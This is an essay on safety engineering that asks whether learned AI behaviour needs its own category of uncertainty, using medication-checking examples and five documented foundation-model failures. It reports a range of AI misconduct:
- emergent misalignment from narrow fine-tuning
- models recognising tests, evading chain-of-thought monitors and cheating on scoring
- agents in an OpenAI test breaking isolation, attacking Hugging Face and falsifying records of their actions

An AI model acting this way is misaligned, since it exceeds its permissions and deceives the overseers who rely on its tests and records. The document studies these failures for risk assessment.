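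Their example is a component that looks for stop signs in pictures from a car's camera. It must miss fewer than 2 in 1,000 signs without giving a warning, and they want 99.99% confidence that it meets this target. If they test it on 100,000 representative pictures of stop signs, it must miss fewer than 149. A component that only just met the target would miss about 200 on average, but it could miss fewer by chance, so the test limit is stricter.

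Kläs and colleagues then drop some of the assumptions that Ladkin and Littlewood insist on, and adjust the calculation to compensate. The component is meant for German roads, but a driver may cross into France. They suppose that 1 in 2,000 uses falls outside the intended conditions and assume the worst, that the component fails every time, which leaves an allowance of about 1.5 misses in 1,000 signs on German roads. Some test pictures may also be mislabelled. If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, and each wrong label could hide a miss, the original limit of 149 falls to 64.

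Making such allowances is more practical than demanding that test and use conditions be identical, but it works only if the allowances are large enough. Kläs and colleagues say that estimating the share of uses outside the intended conditions usually requires cautious expert judgement as well as statistics. They also keep a second argument in the safety case, that the developers have removed faults as far as reasonably practicable. Khlaaf's concern about causes belongs in this second argument, because developers should keep looking for faults even after a good test score.

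### An earlier claim of a new kind of failure

The claim that learned behaviour needs its own category resembles an earlier claim about software, that it fails systematically and therefore has no reliability to measure. In 2015, Littlewood answered the claim about software by reusing a text first written about thirty years earlier. Software failures did arise in a new way, but it did not follow that probability could not describe them.

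The older claim was partly right by the three tests for a distinct kind of uncertainty. The remedies differ, because a technician can replace a worn part, while a design fault requires a design change. The uncertainty also differs somewhat, because engineers are mostly unsure when a worn part will fail, but with a program they are also unsure which inputs it will fail on. Both uncertainties still enter the risk calculation as a failure rate or a pfd, although the figure for software has to meet extra conditions. Software failure therefore changed how engineers prevent failures and gather evidence about them, but it did not require a new kind of quantity.

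Someone who argues for a separate category therefore has to show that an ordinary probability of failure on demand, with its conditions stated, would be wrong or hide a doubt. Showing that training produces failures in an unfamiliar way is not enough. The software precedent does not prove that the argument will fail, nor does it support the view that machine learning adds no new failure modes. Statistical testing worked best for protection systems with a narrow task and a known starting state, and many uses of foundation models have neither.

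IEC 61508 is being revised, and voting on new editions of several parts closed in November 2026. IEC (2026) lists a revised Annex D among the changes, with new wording and examples on software "proven in use". According to IEC, the edition of the software part put to the vote has a separate annex of guidance on data-driven systems. A draft of the definitions, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), introduces "software technology classes" for artificial intelligence. In the draft scope posted by BSI, the British standards body, the standard applies to class I algorithms as it stands, but to class II algorithms only with extra requirements from a separate specification.

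## Where foundation model failures fall in these categories

A missed overdose can count as a systematic failure under IEC 61508 and still leave the safety team unsure about several things. Five documented failures of foundation models are a more direct test of how well the four categories (chance, lack of knowledge, gaps in the analysis and unclear requirements) cover those uncertainties. The evidence for these failures ranges from large sets of test questions to a single incident.

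### Confident guessing

A model that does not know an answer can admit it or guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, compares how often models guess using AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions with a main score that penalises wrong answers. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate". If every answer is right, wrong or withheld, this is

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{withheld}}.$$

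In September 2026, the most accurate model on the firm's leaderboard was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort, a setting that makes it reason for longer. It answered 67% of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate covers only the other third, which it either answered wrongly or declined to answer.

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all questions. Out of 1,000 questions, a model that gets 900 right and has a rate of 60% gives 60 wrong answers, while a model that gets 500 right and has a rate of 20% gives 100. A model could also get a low rate by declining nearly every question. The lowest rate on the same leaderboard was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

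The hospital wants to know how often its model gives a confident verdict on a drug it has no information about. The safety team can name that event but does not know its rate. Running test orders for rare drugs through the model would reduce the uncertainty, and the measured rate would enter the pfd as an ordinary miss rate. This is therefore epistemic uncertainty by all three tests. The team would have to run its own trial, because general-knowledge questions are a poor substitute for medication orders.

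Ou and colleagues also call this kind of failure epistemic, but they mean the model's lack of knowledge, not the safety team's. In their account, a model hallucinates when a prompt falls outside what it learned in training, and the remedies include more training data and letting the model look things up. Two models may lack the same knowledge about a drug, but only the one that guesses puts the patient at risk. The team can also reduce its own uncertainty by measuring precisely how often a model guesses, even if the model learns nothing more about the drug.

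A smaller part of the problem concerns the requirements. If the model abstains on one order in five, pharmacists have to check all of those themselves, and somebody has to decide how many abstentions are worth accepting to avoid one wrong verdict, which more testing cannot settle. The four categories cover most of the rest. A confident tone gives the pharmacist no warning, but a pressure gauge that sticks at "normal" has the same defect, and engineers handle that by fitting a second gauge.

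### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

Two models can have the same pfd and fail in different ways. Suppose the hospital has 2,000 dangerous orders a year. Model A misses the same 12 every time it runs, while model B has an independent 0.6% chance of missing each one on each run, so both miss about 12 a year. If the hospital runs every order three times and alerts the pharmacist when any run flags it, model A still misses 12. Model B misses an order only if all three runs miss it, which happens for about one in 4.6 million dangerous orders.

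Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how much of a model's error is of each type. They ask a model the same question at least 30 times and use the formula

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Their main measure, "error-incoherence", is variance as a share of total error. If one counts error as the squared difference from the right answer, it is 0 for model A and 0.994 for model B. (For multiple-choice questions they mainly use a different measure of distance, but report that squared error gives a similar picture.)

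Delseny and colleagues used "variance" for differences between models trained on slightly different data. Hägele and colleagues keep the trained model fixed and change only the run, so variance in their sense can occur in the single model that the hospital buys.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, which could explain the pattern. To account for this, they also split the runs for each science question at the median reasoning length and compared the two groups. Errors were clearly more inconsistent in the longer runs, though accuracy was about the same.

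Larger models were not reliably more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, variance made up a smaller share of error on easy questions as the models grew. On the hardest questions the share stayed level or rose, but Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. They also collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias did not change.

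Variance fits the aleatory category, and bias fits the definition of systematic failure. The team's uncertainty about which orders a biased model will miss is epistemic. Hägele and colleagues also suggest splitting bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what its designers intended. The second part belongs with specification problems. The researchers believe it was negligible in their tasks, so their study provides little evidence about its size elsewhere.

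Here too, the label "chance" depends on what the tester holds fixed. In the multiple-choice tests, each run also used a different random set of worked examples in the prompt. A tester who used the same examples every time would probably measure less variance.

The formula also needs a known right answer. For safety questions with open-ended answers, Hägele and colleagues could measure how much the answers varied but not how far they were from correct. The formula therefore cannot be applied to a disputed requirement such as morphine for dying patients, and it has no term for hazards that nobody has thought to test.

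The categories fit long tasks less well. An early mistake by an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) changes everything that follows, and Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world usually cannot go back and try again, which rules out averaging over repeated attempts. Ladkin and Littlewood's approach would treat the whole sequence of steps as one demand. That still works in principle, but there are so many possible sequences that a trial can cover only a tiny fraction of them. The evidence is therefore weaker, though it is still evidence about the same thing.

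### Narrow training that spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned, or further trained, language models on examples in which a user asks for computer code and receives code with security holes they hadn't asked for. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that the models could then also give malicious advice, act deceptively and express hostile preferences in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

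Betley and colleagues found that models trained on secure code did not show the effect, so further training on code was not enough to cause it. Neither did models trained on insecure code presented as teaching material, so the security holes alone were not enough either, and the apparent purpose of the code seems to matter.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) later examined activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Judges rated 27.7% of the fine-tuned model's answers as misaligned, with a 95% range of 21.3% to 34.6%. When the researchers removed one pattern from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate fell to 0.0%. Adding the same pattern to the original model produced broad misbehaviour without any fine-tuning, and adding it more strongly produced more misbehaviour.

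The result might have occurred only because removing the pattern damaged the model's ordinary behaviour as an assistant, since the two overlap in the activations. The researchers took out the overlap and repeated the experiment, and the rate was again 0.0%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations recorded before the narrow training could predict how well aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards. If this holds up, a developer might get some warning before training starts.

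*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark from November, describes the cause of the spread as an open question. It also cites evidence that changing the judge or threshold substantially shifts the usual score for identical answers, and that the score does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. A figure like 27.7% therefore depends on the judge as well as the model. The new benchmark measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and pairs each harmful training set with a matched harmless one.

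The right category for a failure depends on what was known at the time. Before anyone had reported the effect, a safety team that fine-tuned a model on code would probably not have listed "gives malicious medical advice" among the hazards, so the uncertainty was ontological. Once the effect had been reported, the team could test for it, but they still didn't know how often it occurred and poorly understood its mechanism. Both of these uncertainties are epistemic, though in Walker and colleagues' terms the mechanism is a case of recognised ignorance.

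One could also blame the specification, because nobody had written down that training on code must not change medical advice. Everyone would have agreed to that requirement as soon as somebody proposed it, so its absence was an unnoticed omission, which is close to ontological uncertainty anyway.

Learned models still differ from written software in practice, because doubt about their behaviour returns far more often. Suppose the hospital's supplier fine-tunes the medication model to write shorter alerts. With the old hand-coded checker, an engineer could trace the program and show that the wording of alerts has no effect on the table of maximum doses, so the table would not need retesting. Nobody can trace the language model in that way, so unless the supplier has other evidence that the change affected only the wording, it has to repeat the whole trial after every round of training. The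 repeated trial measures the same miss rates as the first, so the doubt is still epistemic.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

Developers often test whether a model would misbehave by inventing a situation that gives it the opportunity and recording what it does. The result is misleading if the model behaves differently because it recognises the situation as a test.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) is the safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra and a sister model, Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses its main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

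OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning in the chain of thought about how the model will be graded or rewarded. In separate research, OpenAI defines metagaming more broadly, as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story. Recognising an alignment test is one form of it. In the same research, OpenAI notes that metagaming is not harmful in itself and may not stay legible in the chain of thought.

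Counting such passages therefore leaves two gaps. A model may write that it is probably in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. It may also respond to signs of a test without writing about them, and Mowshowitz believes GPT-6 Astra already did so. An increase in such passages is a reason for concern, but a decrease would be hard to interpret. A few days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

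*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives direct evidence from a small experiment that a model's behaviour can change when the prompt says it is being tested. The task tempted Anthropic's models to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author calls these results very tentative. The work took a couple of days, the figures cover a single task, and the author tested only one added line, picked as the most "telling" change from an earlier post. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with weaknesses in its scoring, so its low rates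 on staged temptations may not carry over to other work.

Models can distort a test in other ways too. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It detected more cheating, including attempts to expose hidden tests, than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The measured length depended heavily on how METR detected the cheating and how it treated those runs.

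In one respect, test recognition is an ordinary gap in knowledge. The team can name the event (the model behaves worse in use than in trials) but does not know how often it happens. The pfd formula can cover this if the input $x$ includes whatever clues reveal a test. The trial's inputs then do not represent those met in use, which is the same fault as in a trial confined to adult wards.

The two problems need different remedies. A team worried about children's orders can collect some from the children's ward, but more tests of the same kind won't supply the missing evidence about test recognition, because each one may contain the clues that change the model's behaviour. Doubt about test recognition also needs a different place in the safety case, because the trial's 95% range doesn't account for it.

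The problem is less severe for the hospital than for the developer. If the hospital runs the model silently alongside its existing checks, the model reads real orders, which need not reveal whether anyone will act on its verdict. A developer who wants to know whether a model would help with something rare and dangerous can't wait for it to come up in use, so they have to stage it, and the model may recognise that it is staged.

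### Agents that organised an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with many AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test scored them. OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

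Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. This was far too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their numbers are best taken as approximate, but the broad account does not depend on any single number.

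Before July, an analyst could well have listed "an agent attacks an outside company". Suppose the analyst had given each of 1,200 agents an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. The expected number of attackers would have been 1.2, and the chance of ten or more below one in a million. Misses at the ten hospitals were also dependent, but only because all ten used the same flawed model. The agents also influenced one another. Of 533 that had been in contact with others for some time before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. The analysis would have omitted any way for separate agents to organise, and refining the 1 in 1,000 estimate would not have corrected that.

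This is the clearest example of ontological uncertainty among the five. Gansch and Adee suggest using the degree of surprise as a guide to it, and one of the investigators, writing for Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "absolutely wild". Even so, the omission is specific to one analysis at one time. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Someone who had studied those training records with this in mind could have listed the hazard two months earlier.

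Unclear instructions do not explain much of what happened. METR found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical and joined anyway. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, which is a fault in the test. Anyone who regards the scoring rule as the real specification could also argue that the rule rewarded the wrong thing. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it cannot settle that argument.

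Developers who want to estimate how often this happens have very little evidence, because 700 agents that influenced one another are closer to one observation than to 700 independent ones.

Unlike a valve, which may fail to record a fault, an agent may also falsify the record of what it did. About 7% of the records METR examined contained some falsified traces of the agent's own actions. The falsifications METR saw were small in scale, and where agents gave a reason, it was to mislead the automatic scorer, not human readers. But learning from use, the main defence against hazards that nobody has listed, relies on an accurate account of what the system did.

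### Verdicts that depend on the definitions

Several of these classifications depend on what "epistemic" means. Drouin and colleagues count even unrecognised omissions as lack of knowledge. On that reading, test recognition is epistemic, and emergent misalignment and the agents' attack were epistemic from the start. Almost the only exceptions are the random part of a model's errors and the choice between guesses and refusals. If "epistemic" covers only named events whose rate is unknown, emergent misalignment and the attack became epistemic only when somebody reported them.

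The classification of two of the failures depends on what "specification" means. If it includes the scoring rule used in training as well as the written requirements, part of a model's consistent error moves into the specification category, and part of the agents' conduct may too. The classification of guessing depends less on definitions, provided the safety case is clear about whose lack of knowledge it describes.

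Test recognition fits worst, and changing the definitions does not help much. It seems epistemic if classified by what is unknown, but more like ontological uncertainty if classified by its remedy and its place in the argument, since the team has to change how it tests instead of testing for longer. It is not an omission either, because the team has already identified the hazard. The poor fit comes from the effect of testing on the evidence. Repeating a hospital's test on unit mix-ups does not change the miss rate, but when a developer stages another temptation, the staging may help produce the good behaviour. The falsified records in the Hugging Face case are a related problem, but there the agents altered the evidence after acting, and investigators could compare it with other sources.

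The evidence for this case is also among the thinnest of the five. It is mostly counts of written remarks and one informal experiment, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is unknown. Whether a poor fit needs its own category is a separate question.

The table uses the narrower meaning of "epistemic" and takes "specification" to mean the written requirements.

| Failure | Aleatory | Epistemic | Ontological | Specification | Left over |
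|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident guessing | Minor | Best fit: unknown rate of guessing on the hospital's orders | No | Partly: how many refusals to accept | Very little |
| Repeated and inconsistent errors | Variance | Which errors repeat | No | Little, unless it includes the training objective | Errors that build up over long tasks |
| Emergent misalignment | Minor | Best fit since its discovery | Best fit before its discovery | Little | No map of what to retest after further training |
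| Test recognition | Minor | Partly: unknown behaviour in use | Partly: more of the same tests do not help | Little | Testing may change the behaviour it measures |
| Agents' attack on Hugging Face | Minor | Since the incident, with very little data | Best fit before the incident | Little, unless it includes the scoring rule | Agents influenced one another and falsified some records |

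## Arguments for and against a separate category

Of the five failures, test recognition fitted the four categories worst. It also supplies one of the premises in the strongest argument for giving learned behaviour a category of its own:

1. Nobody derives a trained model's behaviour from requirements.
2. When the model fails, there is no local fault for an engineer to find and repair.
3. Success on one input says little about similar inputs.
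4. The model may behave differently under test.

The conclusion is that no existing category covers this combination. The premises come from different authors, most of whom stop short of the conclusion.

The argument depends on all the premises being true at once, because engineers normally make up for one weak source of evidence with another. If the hospital has tested its old dose checker too little, someone can read the code. If the code is hard to follow, a tester can try doses just above and below each limit. With a trained model, all of these sources are supposed to be weak, so the safety team would have no stronger one to rely on.

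### Behaviour without written requirements

Putzer and Wozniak's *Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* argues that a neural network's requirements are implicit in its training data rather than set out in a specification, so engineers cannot trace each requirement to the piece of software that meets it. It calls AI a "third kind of technology" beside hardware and software and gives it its own development process, an idea that contributed to the German standard VDE-AR-E 2842-61. However, this argument concerns how to develop AI systems and does not address whether their behaviour is a distinct kind of uncertainty.

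Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, agree that a training set breaks the car standard's assumption that developers can check each step of a design against a full specification. But they find that much of this checking is still possible. Developers can trace the requirement "identify pedestrians" to a hazard, specify what data they need, and check the data they collect against that specification. They can also write some properties as rules. If a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, the software can discard taller detections. The category "pedestrian" itself may be impossible to specify, and a programmer who tried to write it in code would have the same trouble.

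*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the difficulty to open environments, where developers cannot foresee every situation. In its example, an automated car passes a row of parked vehicles just as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The developers never specified that hidden areas may contain people, so the car is going too fast to stop. This would happen whether engineers had trained the software or written it by hand, though if they trained it, they must also include labelled hidden areas in the data. On this account, the problems specific to AI are mainly that the data may be insufficient and that the model is opaque, since it may have up to trillions of interacting parameters.

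This argument is convincing for cars, because both types of software face the same streets. It is slightly less convincing for foundation models, which people use for tasks that nobody would attempt with hand-written rules. The hospital's old dose checker reads a number from a fixed field, while the language model also reads staff remarks, which is why a note saying "dose checked and approved" came to matter. In that sense, adopting the language model opened the system to a less controlled environment. Still, a hand-written program that tried to interpret the same remarks would face the same surprises and would probably handle them worse.

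One can also accept that learned models are less predictable than other systems without putting their behaviour in a separate category of uncertainty. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe current models as "grown", with no complete blueprint of their internal logic, and consider their behaviour fundamentally less predictable than that of traditional engineered systems. They still class the uncertainty as largely epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge. That lack may be very hard to fill, since they expect the uncertainty to last for as long as developers build models this way.

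### Faults, repairs and failure modes

A wrong limit in a dose table is in one place, and a programmer can correct it without changing anything else. Salay and colleagues explain that training a network, by contrast, can produce many solutions that behave alike but differ greatly in structure, and that a slightly different training set may change the structure arbitrarily. This makes it hard to debug a model or reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

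A learned model's wrong outputs can still result from faults. Salay and colleagues list faults in the training set, the learning algorithm and the network's layout. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) fits such faults into the causal chain that safety engineers already use. Limits in the training data or the model's architecture cause an insufficiency in the model, a particular input exposes it, and the model gives a wrong output. A failure follows if later processing does not catch that output.

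For example, the hospital's model misses unit mix-ups when "mcg" follows the number without a space, possibly because the training data contained few orders typed that way. The supplier could add more such orders and retrain the model. It could also insert the missing space before the text reaches the model, which is a local repair even though nobody has found the fault inside the network.

The claim that there is "no local fault" may also be too strong for the network itself. In one experiment on emergent misalignment, removing a single pattern of activations during fine-tuning prevented the effect. It is not known whether a missed overdose has a similarly local cause.

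Repairs to ordinary software can add faults too. Suppose the old checker's conversion routine makes every dose ten times too small, and years ago a programmer compensated by entering one drug's limit ten times too low. Correcting the routine fixes the checks for every other drug but causes false alarms for this one. However, a programmer can retest only the parts that use the routine, while the supplier has to repeat the whole trial after retraining the model. So the premise holds in a weaker form: engineers have more trouble finding a fault in a learned model, and much more trouble saying what else a repair has changed.

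Salay and colleagues consider machine-learning faults distinctive, but not the resulting failure modes, because a fault can only raise the rate of incorrect outputs, and most ordinary software fails the same way. They apply this even to a car that learns to avoid the penalty for getting too near other cars by exploiting a weakness in its sensors, so that it cannot detect how close they are. The cause is a fault in the reward function, and the standard already covers faults.

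That was a reasonable view of the components they had in mind, such as a pedestrian detector. It fits foundation models less well once they act as agents. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, sort failures into four levels:

- A technical component fails, for example by giving a wrong prediction.
- The agent's working loop fails, for example because it trusts an outdated memory or does not stop.
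- The agent's conduct breaks a limit on what it has permission to do.
- A network of agents, or the way people govern it, fails.

In one example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component seems to have failed, but the action is still wrong.

The older claim that every failure is a wrong output still holds almost entirely for the hospital's model, which reads one order and gives one verdict. It doesn't hold for an agent that can change prescriptions, send messages and remember earlier patients, unless one treats the agent's whole task as a single demand. The claim is then too general to help anyone list what might go wrong.

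Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it is invalid. If the model flags a methotrexate overdose only because it has confused two patients, the pharmacist still gets the right warning, so the order adds nothing to the probability of failure on demand (pfd). The confusion is better treated as a sign of a fault that will probably make the model miss errors in other orders.

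New failure modes do not establish a new kind of uncertainty. A team that wonders how often an agent will exceed its permissions has identified the event but doesn't know its rate. Pan and colleagues themselves conclude that established reliability methods are still a usable foundation, although they say new measurements and safeguards are urgently needed.

### Small changes to the input

Nolte and colleagues regard sensitivity to small input changes as the main obstacle to assuring how a model's outputs relate to its inputs. The flexibility that lets a network approximate almost any relationship also means that a slight change in the input can produce a very different output.

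The behaviour of ordinary software can also change abruptly with a small change in input. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter on evaluating critical systems, warns that programs have many sharp choice points at which their behaviour is "highly discontinuous". The old dose checker, for example, might work for every patient with a recorded weight and fail for every patient whose weight is blank. Such discontinuities help explain why Ladkin and Littlewood insist on identical distributions of inputs.

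With written software, however, a tester can see in the code where the program's behaviour branches. A tester who reads "if weight is blank" knows to try a blank weight. Salay and colleagues classify tests around boundary values as directly applicable to machine learning, since a tester can run them without inspecting the model's internals. This works for boundaries in the requirements, such as the maximum dose, but not for boundaries that training created, such as the one between "5 mcg" and "5mcg", until someone happens to find them.

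How much this matters depends on what the team wants to infer. A statistical estimate of the pfd does not need similar inputs to give similar results. If the hospital draws 3,000 dangerous orders at random from those it really receives, and the model catches all of them, the team can be 95% confident that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000. If the pfd were that high, the chance of no misses would be

$$(1-0.001)^{3000}\approx0.05.$$

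The calculation holds however erratic the model is, provided the draws are independent and the model has not changed. But erratic behaviour weakens any inference from these orders to different ones, such as orders from a new children's ward. Safety engineers already had this reason to distrust extrapolation before anyone trained a neural network.

### Software that recognised a test

The evidence that models recognise tests is recent and thin, but software that recognises tests is not new. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. According to the agency's notice of violation, the software used clues such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The emission controls worked fully during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted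 amount of nitrogen oxides.

Like someone testing a foundation model, a regulator who didn't know about this software had good test results but didn't know whether they reflected ordinary use. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by driving the cars on public roads with measuring equipment on board. The hospital can do something similar by running its model on real orders without acting on its output.

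The comparison with Volkswagen fails partly because its engineers wrote the software and knew what it did. Investigators could inspect the code and question the people responsible. Volkswagen also broke US rules that required carmakers to declare any device that altered the emission controls, but the developer of a foundation model can't declare a sensitivity to test clues that the developer doesn't know about. Cars also emit exhaust on every journey, so a few road trips were informative, whereas a model may rarely have an opportunity to do something dangerous in ordinary use.

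The premises have some force in combination, but the argument for a separate category rests largely on two of them, opacity and test recognition. Missing requirements, elusive faults and erratic responses all reduce the evidence about something the team can name, the rate at which the model misses various orders. That leaves a wide range for the rate, but not a new kind of uncertainty. Test recognition is more serious because it casts doubt on whether the trial is evidence about the wards at all. Reading the code could resolve that doubt for written software, but not for an opaque model. The combination of opacity and test recognition matters most where nobody can watch the system in real use.

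### People as a precedent

All four premises are roughly true of people. A pharmacist's skill comes from training and experience, and no manual fully specifies it. Nobody can directly edit the belief that led a pharmacist to make a mistake. A pharmacist who catches one overdose may miss a similar one an hour later, and may well work more carefully when an inspector is present.

Safety engineers have dealt with human error for decades. According to Simon French, of Manchester Business School, human reliability analysis developed in the 1960s and at first treated people like any other component, tracing the consequences of their errors through a fault tree (a diagram of how failures combine to cause an accident). Later methods commonly start from a standard error probability for a type of task and adjust it for the conditions. If a nurse misreads one label in 1,000, and the analyst judges that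 a rushed night shift makes this five times as likely, the estimate becomes 1 in 200. The methods are specific to people, but they produce a probability that can be used in an ordinary risk calculation.

Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, propose applying human reliability analysis to AI systems alongside conventional failure rates. Pan and colleagues use the comparison with humans more narrowly. They recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted service account (a computer account that a program uses). They oppose treating the agent as accountable for its own conduct.

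The precedent of human reliability analysis supports using separate methods for learned models without treating their behaviour as a separate kind of uncertainty. It helps less in choosing those methods, because two features that make human reliability analysis workable are missing or much weaker in foundation models.

Human error analysis can draw on a stable, shared psychology. Irshad and Walsh (2024), in *Identifying Human Errors and Error Mechanisms from Accident Reports*, note that analysts have used one method, with minor changes, in nuclear power, railways, shipping and air traffic management. They attribute this partly to a common model of human thinking that explains many errors in any industry. However, their search of accident reports found nine types of human error on railways and fourteen in aviation, with only three appearing in both. They judged that most of the rest could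 still inform work in the other industry, with some engineering judgement. People change slowly enough for decades-old records to stay relevant, but a supplier may replace its language model within months, and there are no good grounds to assume that the same conditions cause errors in the new model as in the old.

The other is partial independence. A hospital that asks a second pharmacist to check an order gets a different person, with different experience and a different night's sleep. A second copy of the model is much less useful. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often agents running the same model got the same forecasting questions wrong, and found an average correlation of 0.68 between their errors. By a standard formula, $N$ agents whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$ are worth

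$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.68 are therefore worth about 1.4. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% that a single agent achieved alone.

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found a similar pattern in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players must interpret one another's hints. Copies of one model misread a teammate at the same time far more often than they would if their errors were independent. Mixing different models helped, but some situations were hard for all of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that different models share errors, and that they share more when each is accurate or when they come from the same developer. A hospital that buys its second checker from another supplier should therefore not assume that the two checkers' errors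 will be independent.

People share errors too, for instance when two pharmacists learned from the same outdated textbook, or when the second trusts the first. Engineers' standard way to allow for shared failures is to add a "common cause" term to the calculation. The textbook chapter on Littlewood and Rushby's work does this for a system with two protection channels, and *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) uses a similar term to estimate the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of several language-model agents that vote.

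Suppose two copies of the hospital's model each miss 0.6% of dangerous orders, and the hospital alerts the pharmacist if either copy flags an order. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same order 0.0036% of the time, or about once in 14 years at 2,000 dangerous orders a year. Now suppose that a shared cause defeats both copies on 0.4% of orders, and that each independently misses about 0.2% of the rest. The chance that both miss an order is then

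$$0.004+0.996\times0.002^2\approx0.004,$$

or about eight misses a year. The error from assuming independence is enormous, but the correction uses familiar arithmetic. The hard part is finding out how large the shared cause is.

### Four positions

The simplest position is that learned behaviour brings no new uncertainty. Pai (2025) makes the best case for it in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, treating a trained model that has stopped learning as deterministic. The pfd formula then gives the model's probability of failure, with every $f(x)$ equal to 0 or 1.

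Pai applies this to a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a restricted area. A neural network searches camera images for "No Entry" signs. An earlier safety assessment allowed 4 failures in 10,000 flights from missed signs. Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 to allow for the average number of signs and length of a flight, and uses the result as a target for the learned component. Pai expects learned components to need such a target as well as aviation's usual process requirements for software, so even someone who sees nothing new in the uncertainty may have to change established practice. The position is weakest where the calculation requires a probability distribution of inputs that includes the clues by which a model might recognise a test, because nobody has such a distribution.

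People who believe in a new kind of uncertainty can point to that gap. Their best argument is that the object under test may influence the evidence about itself, without anyone having intended it or being able to look up how. But this argument does not apply to the missed "mcg" orders, the unknown rate of guessing or the differences between training runs, so a category covering all "learned behaviour" would be far too broad.

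The closest category in the literature is "behavioral uncertainty", which *Safe AI* (2022) attributes to the approximate nature of learning algorithms. It appears in a long list that also includes uncertainty about the operating context, the hazards, the safe limits of operation and the human who is supposed to take over. These are sources of uncertainty, and several of them can produce the same kind, so a separate entry in the list does not establish a separate kind.

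That suggests a third position, in which learned behaviour is a new place where familiar kinds of uncertainty occur. Walker and colleagues' distinction between an uncertainty's location and its nature is compatible with this. Burton's causal chain is the best worked-out version. It places training data, the model and later processing at separate points between the cause of a fault and the failure, and it lists ontological uncertainty, meaning insufficient knowledge about the inputs, among the causes. This position would explain why the problem looks new to engineers even though the old vocabulary still works. The hospital's team could also use it to check whether the weakness is in the supplier's data, the trained model or the software that handles the model's verdict. Test recognition is again hard to place. A team can locate the tendency in the model, but the doubt is about whether the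 trial and the wards are alike in the ways the model responds to, and that similarity isn't a property of any single component.

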